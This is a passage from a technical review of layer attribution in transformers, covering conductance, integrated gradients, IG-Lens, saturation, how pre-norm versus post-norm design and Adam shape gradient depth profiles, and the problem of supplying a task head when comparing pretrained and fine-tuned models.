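Let h_l(α) be the complete hidden state after layer l, for all tokens, when the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Everything that reaches the output from the input passes through this state, so F can be written as a function of it alone. Call that function G_l; it consists of all the layers after l and the head. Summing the conductance over the entries j of the hidden state gives

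Σ_j ∫₀¹ (∂G_l/∂h_lj)(dh_lj/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) G_l(h_l(α)) dα

= G_l(h_l(1)) − G_l(h_l(0))

= F(x) − F(x′)

The first step uses the chain rule, and the second uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. The result does not depend on l, so if a computed profile slopes, the sum over the path has too few points.

This property is useful within a layer, where the scores divide a fixed total among the units, but the total doesn't show whether one layer matters more than another. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) uses conductance, integrated gradients and gradient times activation to score the units in the last layer of a ModernBERT model fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease. The paper describes the disagreement between such methods as a problem in its own right.

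A published conductance profile that rises or falls across layers must therefore have measured something other than each layer's signed total. The researchers may have summed absolute values. If one layer has two units with conductances of 5 and −2, and the next has two with 3 and 0, both signed totals are 3, but the absolute totals are 7 and 3. The absolute total drops only because the first layer's 5 and −2 partly cancel in the signed total.

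Alternatively, the sum may cover only part of the hidden state. BERT's classification head reads only the marker token, so at layer 12 that token's conductance equals the full total, F(x) − F(x′). If the baseline leaves the marker's own embedding unchanged, its conductance before layer 1 is zero, so a profile of the marker token alone starts at zero and ends at the full total. This profile shows where information from the other tokens reaches the marker, which is different from how important each layer is.

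The profile can also slope if each layer has its own baseline. If integrated gradients is applied directly to h_l, along a straight line from a vector of zeros, the total is F(x) − G_l(0), and a model given zeros at layer 3 may produce a different output from one given zeros at layer 9. The zero baseline also causes a numerical problem in pre-norm models. On the line from zero to the last hidden state, the final normalisation gives almost the same result everywhere except very close to zero, so nearly all of the change in F happens there and a sum over 20 evenly spaced points misses most of it.

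Finally, researchers can apply the method to f_l, which is what each block adds to the hidden state, instead of to the whole hidden state. The scores then measure something about the layer, but they no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

### A two-block example

A network with one number as its hidden state makes these differences concrete. The input is h0 = 1. The first block adds a copy of its input and the second adds half of its input:

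h1 = h0 + h0 = 2

h2 = h1 + 0.5 · h1 = 3

The output F is h2, and the baseline is an input of zero, which gives an output of zero. The derivative of F is 1.5 with respect to h1 and 1 with respect to h2.

| Score | After or for block 1 | After or for block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance of the whole state | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Gradient times block output | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Ablation effect | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
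| Increase in the readout | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Whole-state conductance is 3 at both depths, consistent with the proof. Gradient times block output is larger for block 1 because block 2 amplifies what block 1 adds. This product equals the ablation effect only because the network is linear.

The block scores of 1.5 and 1 add up to 2.5, but bypassing both blocks lowers the output by only 2, from 3 to 1. The extra 0.5 is the half of block 1's output that block 2 adds again. It disappears if either block is missing, so both scores include it. No way of dividing it between the blocks is uniquely correct, so a profile whose scores must add up to the total has to divide it by convention.

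The values in the last row of the table are calculated by treating the hidden state as if it were already the output. The value is 1 before the first block, 2 after it, and 3 after the second block. The two increases of 1 add up to the total effect of the blocks, but they assign the shared 0.5 entirely to block 2.

### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the same kind of readout to find the layers at which a language model's predicted token gains its probability. Let f(h) be the probability of that token when the model's final normalisation and output matrix are applied directly to a hidden vector h. Applying this readout to intermediate layers is an older technique called the logit lens. Nguyen integrates the gradient of f along a path that starts at a baseline vector, the average over the token positions in the sequence, and passes through the hidden states of the chosen layers in order.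 Each layer's score is the integral over the segment that ends at its hidden state.

The integral of a gradient along a segment is the difference between the function's values at the two ends, so for successive layers in the chosen set

IG_l = f(h_l) − f(h_(l-1))

When these are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends remain:

Σ_l IG_l = f(h_last) − f(h_base)

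The sum is exact because f is the same function at every depth. Conductance instead uses G_l, the whole network remaining after layer l. Since G_l(h_l) equals F(x) at every l, successive differences would all be zero. IG-Lens has nonzero differences because its readout leaves out the later layers.

This is also its main limitation. A layer may write something that the final readout cannot use but that a later layer turns into the answer. IG-Lens then assigns the gain to the later layer, just as the increases in the readout gave block 1 a score of 1 even though removing it caused a drop of 1.5. Nguyen acknowledges this and says that readers who want a layer's total effect should use direct logit attribution, which applies the output matrix to each component's own contribution. But that method also ignores what later layers do with the contribution, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point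 out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Activation patching does capture these later effects.

Despite its name, IG-Lens needs no gradients in its default form. Nguyen's estimator sums the observed changes in probability along each segment, and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the difference between two logit-lens probabilities. IG-Lens therefore has the same bias at intermediate layers that Nguyen criticises in the logit lens.

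Nguyen also describes conductance as giving each layer its own baseline, but Dhamdhere and colleagues define it with one baseline input for the whole network. The two methods differ in that conductance divides the total among the units of one layer, while IG-Lens divides it among the layers.

Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, answering a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the token "capital", layer 12 has a score of 0.96 out of a total of 1.00. But layer 12 is the lowest layer chosen, so its score covers everything between the baseline and layer 12, and the probability could have appeared much earlier. For "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", the largest score is 0.59, at layer 16.

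The example shows that the arithmetic works. Nguyen proposes an ablation test of whether the scores are meaningful but does not run it in the paper. If they are meaningful, removing the layer where IG-Lens places a prediction should reduce the token's probability more than removing other layers.

### Saturation

A component can matter a great deal while its gradient is close to zero. This is called saturation, and it affects every score that uses the gradient at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

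f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation. Integrated gradients averages a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, multiplies the result of 0.5 by the distance of 2, and gets the correct total of 1.

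*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies attention as one of several places where transformers saturate. Suppose a token gives 0.999 of its attention to one other token, and a patch lowers the pre-softmax score for that weight by 10. The slope predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.01, to 0.99, but it falls to 0.04.

Gradients can also shrink because the output saturates. With two labels, the derivative of a probability p with respect to the difference in logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This is one reason Dhamdhere et al. and Shrikumar et al. differentiate a score from before the softmax. Saturation affects comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning tends to make a classifier more confident, which shrinks gradients for reasons unrelated to any particular layer.

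Attribution patching gives every component a score of zero when the measure is the KL divergence between a model's predictions with and without a patch, because the gradient of that divergence is exactly zero where there is no patch. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using task-specific measures, such as a difference in logits.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that the attribution patching formula is unreliable where the gradient at the original activation is near zero. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that attribution patching scores correlated negatively with measured patching effects in small models at the end of training, when gradients had become small.

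How much it helps to average gradients along a path depends on the number of points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output changes by 0.993 while the gradient at the input is only 0.034. These figures fit the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) between 0 and 1. The usual sum, which takes the gradient at the end of each step, gives 0.58 with 5 points, 0.87 with 20 and 0.97 with 100. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.95 with 5 points. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients also closely estimate the true effect of patching the whole hidden state at the model's readout. When each pair of inputs is used in both directions, the error of ordinary attribution patching is about twice that of the midpoint estimate and has the opposite sign.

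Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, combines path averaging with edge attribution patching. It blends the embeddings of the two inputs in m different proportions, computes the gradient at v's input for each blend, and multiplies the average gradient by z′_u − z_u. They use m = 5, so the method needs about five times as many gradient passes as the original. It also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient of the divergence is not zero at the blended inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that a similar method, which blends the outputs of each component instead of the inputs, was slower and about as effective.

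EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along a path by the total change in an activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step along the path by the activation's change over that step. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but a transformer's nonlinear layers can make that rate vary. EAP-IG scores therefore may not add up to the change in the output.

Kramár and colleagues handle saturated attention with less computation by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the patch and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes. They also describe an error unrelated to flat gradients, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If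 the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer.

A score based on the gradient at a single point can also be too large. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the output is max(x − 1, 0) and x is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1. Conductance from a baseline of zero gives 0.1.

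A path-averaged score avoids saturation but is still not equivalent to ablation. Suppose the two-block network's output is capped, so that F is the smaller of h2 and some limit. Each cell below gives the value for block 1 and then block 2, and the last column is the conductance of what each block adds.

| Output | Ablation effect | Gradient times block output | Conductance of block output |
|---|---|---|---|
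| No ceiling | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| Ceiling of 2.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.25, 0.83 |
| Ceiling of 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.33 |

With a ceiling of 2.5, the gradient is zero for both blocks, although removing either one lowers the output. Path averaging ranks the blocks correctly, but its values are somewhat too high. With a ceiling of 1, the input alone reaches the ceiling, so neither block is needed. Conductance still assigns importance to both, because both raised the output along the path from the baseline.

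The choice of path also affects the scores. Suppose F = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the full output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Changing the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each input 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

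## How architecture and optimiser shape a depth profile

The gradient reaching layer 3 of BERT-base has passed back through nine later layers, each of which can change its magnitude and direction. A depth profile therefore depends on the network's structure as well as the task. The optimiser then determines how much each layer's parameters change in response, so a profile of gradients and a profile of parameter changes can have quite different shapes.

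### The product over later layers

Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state h_l. Let J_k be the Jacobian of f_k, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Layer k computes h_(k-1) + f_k(h_(k-1)), so its full derivative is I + J_k, where the identity matrix I comes from the additive path. The chain rule gives

g_(k-1) = (I + J_k)ᵀ g_k

Repeating this from the last layer, L, down to layer l + 1 gives

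g_l = (I + J_(l+1))ᵀ (I + J_(l+2))ᵀ … (I + J_L)ᵀ g_L

The gradient on layer l's weights is (∂f_l/∂θ_l)ᵀ g_l, so it inherits the whole product and adds one factor of its own.

If each layer lengthens the gradient by 10% during backpropagation, the gradient at h_1 in a 12-layer model is 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9, times as long as the gradient at h_12. If each layer shortens it by 10%, the gradient at h_1 is only 0.31 times as long. Relative to h_12, the two models' gradients at h_1 differ ninefold, even if the task is the same.

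A layer can also rotate the gradient. If a layer adds (3, 0) to the hidden state and the gradient there is (1, 0), gradient times activation is 3. If a later layer rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), this product becomes 0, although the gradient's length stays the same.

The labels and the loss affect the formula only through g_L. The Jacobians depend on the weights and the input text, so in a pretrained model, two tasks that label the same sentences differently have the same product of Jacobians. Their profiles can still differ, because a matrix may lengthen vectors in one direction and shorten them in another. But the network determines part of a profile's shape, and even an untrained model has a depth profile.

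Multiplying out the brackets gives I, plus each Jacobian, plus products of two or more Jacobians. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) notes that a pre-norm model always keeps the I term, a direct route from the output to every layer, but that this puts no lower limit on the total gradient. For example, if the hidden state is a single number and every J is −0.5, each factor is 0.5 and eleven of them multiply to 0.0005. The expansion still contains a 1, but the other terms almost cancel it.

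For the direct route to preserve the gradient, the additive path must also have a scale of exactly 1. *Transforming Rank* (2026) considers layers that compute λh + βf(h), where the direct route from layer L back to layer l multiplies the gradient by λ^(L−l). Over 23 layers, a λ of 0.9 leaves about 9% of the gradient, and a λ of 1.1 makes it about nine times larger.

*LAARA* (2026), a method for setting the inner width of each layer's LoRA correction, relies on a proof that gradients never grow as they pass back to earlier layers. The proof bounds each layer's full Jacobian by the activation function's steepest slope times a limit on the weights, and the conclusion follows only if that bound is at most 1. With an additive path, the full Jacobian is I + J_k. The identity already has a norm of 1, so adding even a small J_k can push the norm above 1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) measured a counterexample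 in a looped language model, which runs the same stack of layers several times. In its 24-layer pre-norm stack, the gradient norm on the first layer's weights was about eight times that on the last layer's.

### Gradient size in post-norm and pre-norm models

In the backward pass, layer normalisation divides the gradient by the same amount as it divided the vector in the forward pass. A post-norm model normalises after the addition, so this division scales both I and J_k, whereas in a pre-norm model it scales only J_k. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) traces a training failure to this difference, since a larger vector entering the normalisation shrinks the whole gradient in a post-norm model but only part of it in a pre-norm one.

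Xiong and colleagues worked out the consequences for models with random initial weights, assuming one attention head, uniform attention and normally distributed inputs. Here d is the number of entries in the hidden vector.

| At initialisation | Post-norm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the vector, layer l | 1.5d before the feed-forward part's normalisation | Between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d |
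| Bound on the last feed-forward gradient as L grows | Constant | Falls as 1/√L |
| Gradient norm from first layer to last | Likely to rise | Roughly level |

In post-norm models, dividing by √1.5 at every layer multiplies the gradient estimate for layer l by (2/3)^((L−l)/2), which is 0.11 at layer 1 of a 12-layer model. In pre-norm models, the final normalisation divides every layer's gradient by about √L. This cannot change the order of layers within a model, but it gives a 48-layer model roughly half the gradient norm of a 12-layer one.

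Xiong and colleagues checked these predictions on a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. The gradient norm on the feed-forward matrices rose toward the output in the post-norm version and stayed almost level in the pre-norm version.

BERT may not follow the post-norm pattern, because it has no decoder. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proved under similar assumptions that gradients do not shrink toward the early layers of a post-norm encoder, and confirmed this in 18-layer translation models at initialisation. It found shrinkage only in post-norm decoders, mostly where the gradient passes through encoder-decoder attention, which BERT does not have.

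The factor of 2/3 accounts only for the normalisation. In the simplified setting of Xiong and colleagues, backpropagating through a feed-forward sublayer and its residual connection (I + J) multiplies the squared gradient by about 1.5, which cancels the 2/3. The increase comes from the random weights, which add a component in a new direction with about half the original squared size. The studies also measured different gradients, with Xiong and colleagues using gradients on weights, averaged over batches, and Liu and colleagues using gradients on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

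Training changes these patterns. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through its first 6.3 billion training tokens. In the pre-norm version, the variance of the hidden state grew linearly with depth at the start of training but roughly exponentially later. *Mix-LN* (2024) explains that as the hidden state grows, a deep pre-norm layer's derivative approaches the identity matrix, so the layer passes the gradient back almost unchanged. In post-norm models, the vectors entering the normalisation also grow during training, and the gradient shrinkage compounds over the layers.

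*Closing the Loop* found an extreme case in the post-norm version of its looped model. The gradients on the first 23 layers were 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than the gradient on the 24th, and the loss stopped improving early. BERT trained successfully, so its gradients cannot have behaved like this throughout.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) plotted gradient norms by layer while fine-tuning the 24-layer BERT on RTE, a GLUE task. They compared a successful run with a failed one that ended up no better than always guessing the more common label. In the failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients. In the successful run, gradients were small until about the 70th update and then grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, showed the same contrast.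 Gradient profiles can therefore differ greatly between runs with the same architecture, task and data.

A layer's gradient norm also depends on its activations, because the gradient on a weight matrix is the product of the values entering the matrix and the gradient arriving at its output. Large activations therefore produce large gradients, as Kim and colleagues show for the second feed-forward matrix of a pre-norm model. The extra output normalisation in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 limits this effect because it divides by a quantity that grows with the activations, so gradient patterns differ among "GPT-style" models.

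The raw gradient profiles of BERT and Llama can differ even if both models use their layers for a task in the same way, because each layer's gradient depends on the product of the Jacobians of the later layers. Converting the scores to ranks does not fix this, because that product can also change the order of the layers. Comparing two copies of the same architecture removes the architectural difference, although fine-tuning still alters the Jacobians.

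### From gradient to step size

With plain SGD, a layer whose gradient is ten times as large moves ten times as far. Most transformers train with Adam or AdamW, which largely remove this difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. After correcting both for having started at zero, the optimiser changes the weight by

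Δ = −α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸. Multiplying all the gradients by c multiplies both m and √v by c, which cancels. In the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for nearly every weight. With a learning rate of 0.00002, each of BERT-base's layers, with its 7.1 million weights, therefore moves a distance of about 0.05, whatever the length of its gradient.

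*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) summarises how step size depends on the optimiser. SGD's steps scale with the learning rate times the gradient, Adam's with the learning rate alone, and those of Adafactor, another common optimiser, with the learning rate times the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues observed the optimiser's effect in an 18-layer pre-norm encoder, whose layers had unequal gradients but changed by similar amounts from one epoch to the next.

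Gradient size affects how much a step lowers the loss under both SGD and Adam. Suppose every derivative in one layer is ten times as large as in another layer with the same number of weights. To first order, an SGD step on the first layer lowers the loss 100 times as much, because both the slope and the distance are ten times as large. Adam's first step moves both layers equally far, so changing the first layer lowers the loss ten times as much. *GRASS* describes its gradient score as a relative ranking of "short-term optimization impact". That interpretation still holds under Adam, but the score no longer predicts which layers will move furthest.

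Adam responds to how consistent a gradient is. If a weight's derivative keeps the same sign through the 234 updates of an RTE run, the weight travels about 234α at a constant learning rate α. If the sign is random at each update, the steps largely cancel and the weight typically ends up about 15α from where it began, even if the derivative is the same size. Gradient size also matters when it is close to or below the constant ε. A steady derivative of 10⁻⁹ yields a step of only about 0.09α, so a layer with extremely small gradients hardly moves.

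Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT without Adam's bias correction, which compensates for starting its moving averages at zero. With a steady gradient, omitting the correction makes the first step 3.2 times as large and the tenth step 6.5 times as large. The omission affects all layers equally but makes failed runs more likely. Mosbach and colleagues found that restoring the correction made training on RTE more stable for BERT and ALBERT.

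Many fine-tuning recipes give lower layers smaller learning rates. *Learning Rate Engineering* (2026) traces this to Howard and Ruder's 2018 method ULMFiT, which divides the rate by 2.6 for each layer further down. Recipes for BERT reduce the rate much less. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) recommends multiplying it by 0.95 per layer, and *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) tests multipliers of 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.95, the bottom layer of a 12-layer model trains at 57% of the top layer's rate, and the bottom layer of a 24-layer model at 31%.

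Adam's step size follows the learning rate, so layer-wise learning-rate decay makes weights change more in later layers even if the layers are otherwise identical. It cannot affect a gradient profile computed before training. The benefit to accuracy can be slight. On film reviews, *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* reports an error rate of 5.40% with a decay of 0.95 and 5.42% with none.

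### Where fine-tuning changes the hidden state

Billa measured how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states in 240 runs on 15 models of 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were three encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa), ten decoders from the OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 and CodeGen families, and two models that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. All runs used sentences from Wikipedia and self-supervised objectives, such as predicting masked or next words.

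For each run, Billa fed 290 fixed inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the hidden state over the tokens. At each of seven depths, this gives a matrix X from before and a matrix Y from after, with one row per input. Billa compared them in two ways, after subtracting each column's mean:

- Procrustes distance scales both matrices to length 1, rotates Y to fit X as closely as possible, and takes the length of the remaining difference. It runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41.
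- CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how the two matrices arrange the inputs relative to one another: CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). The amount of change is 1 − CKA, between 0 and 1.

Neither measure counts a pure rotation of the hidden states as a change. Billa then fitted a straight line through the seven values, with depth running from 0 to 1. A positive slope means the changes tend to get larger toward the output.

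The slope was positive on both measures in 189 of the 190 runs that Billa groups as standard training. The exception, a CodeGen run with frozen normalisation weights, had a slope of about −0.03. The 190 runs cover five set-ups: AdamW with a learning-rate decay of 0.95 per layer, AdamW with the same learning rate for every layer, LoRA, frozen normalisation weights, and a frozen bottom half. Only the first uses the decay, so the decay cannot be the main cause of the slope. For BERT-base trained on masked words, the slope is 0.265 with the decay and 0.257 without it, the latter calculated from Billa's published profile.

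A depth profile can have a positive slope even when the middle layers changed more than the last ones. Billa also trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, an objective that gives two noisy versions of a sentence similar vectors. The Procrustes distance, which measures how much the hidden states changed, was 0.13 at the first depth, between 1.14 and 1.18 from depth 0.40 to 0.90, and 0.57 at the end. The fitted slope was still 0.418.

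Architecture had a large effect on how concentrated the change was. When the change measured by CKA is summed over the seven depths, the last depth accounts for 41% of the total in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia, 98% in GPT-2 and all of it in OPT. Billa suggests that the models route information differently. Very large hidden-state values, which Kim and colleagues describe in pre-norm models, could also contribute. Both measures are relative to the total size of the matrix, so a few huge entries can hide changes in the rest.

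The objective mainly affected the steepness. Billa compared the gradients of different objectives at the last hidden state, which is g_L in the product above. In eight of nine models, objectives whose gradients differed more from those of pretraining tended to produce steeper slopes. Next-sentence prediction gave BERT-base a slope of 1.164, more than four times the slope for masked-word prediction, although its average gradient per example was smaller. Its gradients were much more consistent across examples because the pretrained head initially classified 88% of the inputs as "next sentence", when only half were. Adam's sensitivity to consistency may explain this result, but Billa did not test this.

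### The equal-step control

Billa asked whether the slope arises only because later layers receive larger updates. In the equal-step control, AdamW proposes an update ΔW for a layer with weights W, and the control rescales it:

W_new = W + 0.001 · (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of the norm of its own weights at each step, in the direction of AdamW's update, so unequal relative step sizes cannot cause any slope that remains in the depth profile.

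| Model and objective | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m, next word | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B, next word | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m, next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B, next word | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| OPT-125m, SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |

Among the small models, the result depended partly on how the layers are built. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 pass the attention part's output into the feed-forward part, and they kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. In Pythia and CodeGen, both parts read the same hidden state in parallel. Of their eight slopes, two stayed clearly positive, two were close to zero and four turned negative. This pattern did not hold in larger models. Pythia-1.4B had a steeper slope under the control than in standard training, while OPT-1.3B's slope fell by more than half. Each of these two results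 comes from a single run.

The full profiles give a different impression from the slopes. These are Procrustes distances:

| Run | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| BERT-base, equal-step | 0.292 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.512 |
| BERT-base, bottom half frozen | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.219 | 0.323 |
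| Pythia-160m, standard | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Pythia-160m, equal-step | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 |

BERT's slope barely falls under the control, but its hidden states change about twice as much overall, so the control removes much of the relative difference between early and late layers. The last depth changes 1.8 times as much as the first under the control, compared with 5 times in standard training. Pythia-160m's slope of zero is also misleading, because its profile has a large hump in the middle.

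The BERT comparison is not perfectly matched either, because standard training ran for three epochs with the learning-rate decay and the control ran for one epoch without it. Measuring the standard run on Wikipedia sentences instead of the original mathematical and relational inputs also lowers its slope, from 0.265 to 0.207, a larger drop than the control produces.

Billa presents the control as removing differences in gradient size. AdamW already removes most of these differences from its update steps, so the control acts largely on what remains, such as learning-rate decay and differences in weight size and gradient consistency.

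Even equal changes to every layer could produce a slope, because each hidden state reflects all the changes below it. In the run with the bottom half frozen, the distance at depth 0.40 was still 0.090, compared with 0.113 in standard training. This change presumably came from the table of token vectors below the frozen layers. A change in the hidden state after layer 5 may therefore come from below layer 5, and it does not measure how much the output depends on that layer.

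The control can also amplify noise. SimCSE produces almost no gradient in the decoders' early layers, but the control still applies full-sized updates to them. In OPT-125m, this raised the distance at the first depth from 0.009 to 1.19, close to the maximum, and turned the slope negative. Billa attributes such reversals to noisy updates, so they are poor evidence of where the model needed to change.

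Billa left out classification, so the study gives no slope for a GLUE model with a new task head. Billa also notes that equal relative steps can have unequal effects on a model's behaviour, and suggests weighting the steps by Fisher information, which would take considerably more computation.

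## Comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version

Besides the model's weights, a layer score depends on the examples, the output or loss being differentiated, the head that produces that output, any baseline, and how researchers normalise the raw scores. A difference between the layer scores of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy is due to fine-tuning alone only if all these other factors stay the same.

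It is easy to use the same examples for both models. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) tracks gradients on a fixed set of 128 training examples in the last few blocks of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3 during fine-tuning on six GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. It also counts each training run, not each checkpoint, as one observation. Checkpoints from the same run are closely related, so a ranking that stays the same at five of them is weaker evidence than one that recurs in five separate runs.

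The baseline is harder to control. An all-zero input is the same for both models, but fine-tuning can change the model's output for it. The task head is even harder to control because a pretrained model doesn't have one.

### The missing head

Suppose a head multiplies the marker token's last hidden state h by one vector per label, w_1 and w_2. Ignoring the bias, the difference between the two logits is

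z = (w_1 − w_2) · h

and its gradient with respect to h is w_1 − w_2. Backpropagation starts from this vector, so the head determines which direction of the hidden state the layer scores describe. There are four obvious ways to supply a head for the pretrained model.

| Head on the pretrained body | What the "before" profile describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New random head | Sensitivity of the last hidden state in a random direction | Contains almost nothing about the labels |
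| Head fitted while the body stays frozen | How a simple classifier uses the pretrained features | Depends on how the head was trained |
| Pretraining head with label words | The model's preference for one word over another | Depends on the wording, and ordinary fine-tuning discards this head |
| Head from the fine-tuned model | How the pretrained body affects a readout learned later | Pretrained hidden states may not suit this head |

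A random head is the easiest to attach, and averaging over many of them removes the dependence on any one draw. If the entries of w_1 − w_2 are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared gradient norm of z on layer l is

σ² · ‖∂h/∂θ_l‖²

The second factor is the sum of the squared derivatives of every entry of h with respect to every weight in the layer. It is a property of the pretrained model and does not depend on the labels.

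Taking the gradient of the loss instead of z makes little difference. A new head with small weights gives both labels a probability near 0.5, so the loss gradient is about half the gradient of z, with a sign that depends on the label. A Fisher score squares the gradient, which removes the sign, so reversing half the labels would barely change the score from a new two-label head. Labels matter more if researchers average the gradients before taking the norm, because the signs then determine which gradients cancel.

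Fitting a head on the frozen body brings in the labels without changing any pretrained weights. But fine-tuning trains its own head, so the two profiles come from different heads as well as different bodies. How the first head is fitted can also matter a great deal, as Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found for image models in *How to Probe*. They trained linear heads on frozen networks with either ordinary cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class.

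Changing only the head's loss raised this share from 52% to 92% for a ResNet-50 pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. These figures are for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. For gradient times input, the improvement was consistent only in networks with a special interpretable architecture. Accuracy barely changed; in a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, the two heads scored 77.2% and 77.6%. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the head's training affected the attributions more than the choice of pretraining method did.

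They suggest that part of the reason is that softmax gives the same output when the same amount is added to every logit. Adding the same vector to the head's weights for every class therefore leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit. Gairola and colleagues constructed two equivalent heads this way. For one class, the share of attribution on the correct image was 65.7% with one head and 11.9% with the other.

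Their attributions are to pixels, but the same problem affects layers. Suppose layer A adds (2, 0) to the last hidden state and layer B adds (0, 1). The head's vectors are (1, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1) for "negative". Adding (0, 5) to both vectors doesn't change any prediction.

| Output | Layer A and layer B, original head | Layer A and layer B, shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" logit | 2, 0 | 2, 5 |
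| "Positive" minus "negative" logit | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |

The shift moves layer B from irrelevant to most important if the score uses only the "positive" logit. The difference in logits is safer because the added vector cancels. The vector also cancels in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is safe because the loss's derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero.

Using label words avoids the need for a new classification head. For example, one can add "It was" and a masked word after a film review, then subtract the logit for "terrible" from the logit for "great". Both models can use the same two output vectors if fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. This method suits decoders, which usually keep their output matrix during fine-tuning. It does not explain an ordinary BERT classifier, which uses a different head. A different prompt or pair of words could also change the layer importance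 profile.

Putting the fine-tuned head on the pretrained body makes the output the same function of h in both models, so any difference between the profiles comes from the body. But the head was trained together with the fine-tuned body. On the pretrained model's hidden states, it may classify no better than chance, in which case we can learn little from its gradient about what the pretrained model could do on the task.

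Running each body with both the fitted head and the fine-tuned head gives four profiles and takes little extra computation. If the two bodies differ in the same way with either head, the difference is less likely to come from the head.

### Confidence and gradient size

Even with a suitable head, raw gradient norms can fall sharply as fine-tuning makes a model more confident. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the correct label's logit is p − 1. With two labels, and z now the correct logit minus the other one, the gradient on layer l is

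∇_l L = −(1 − p) ∇_l z

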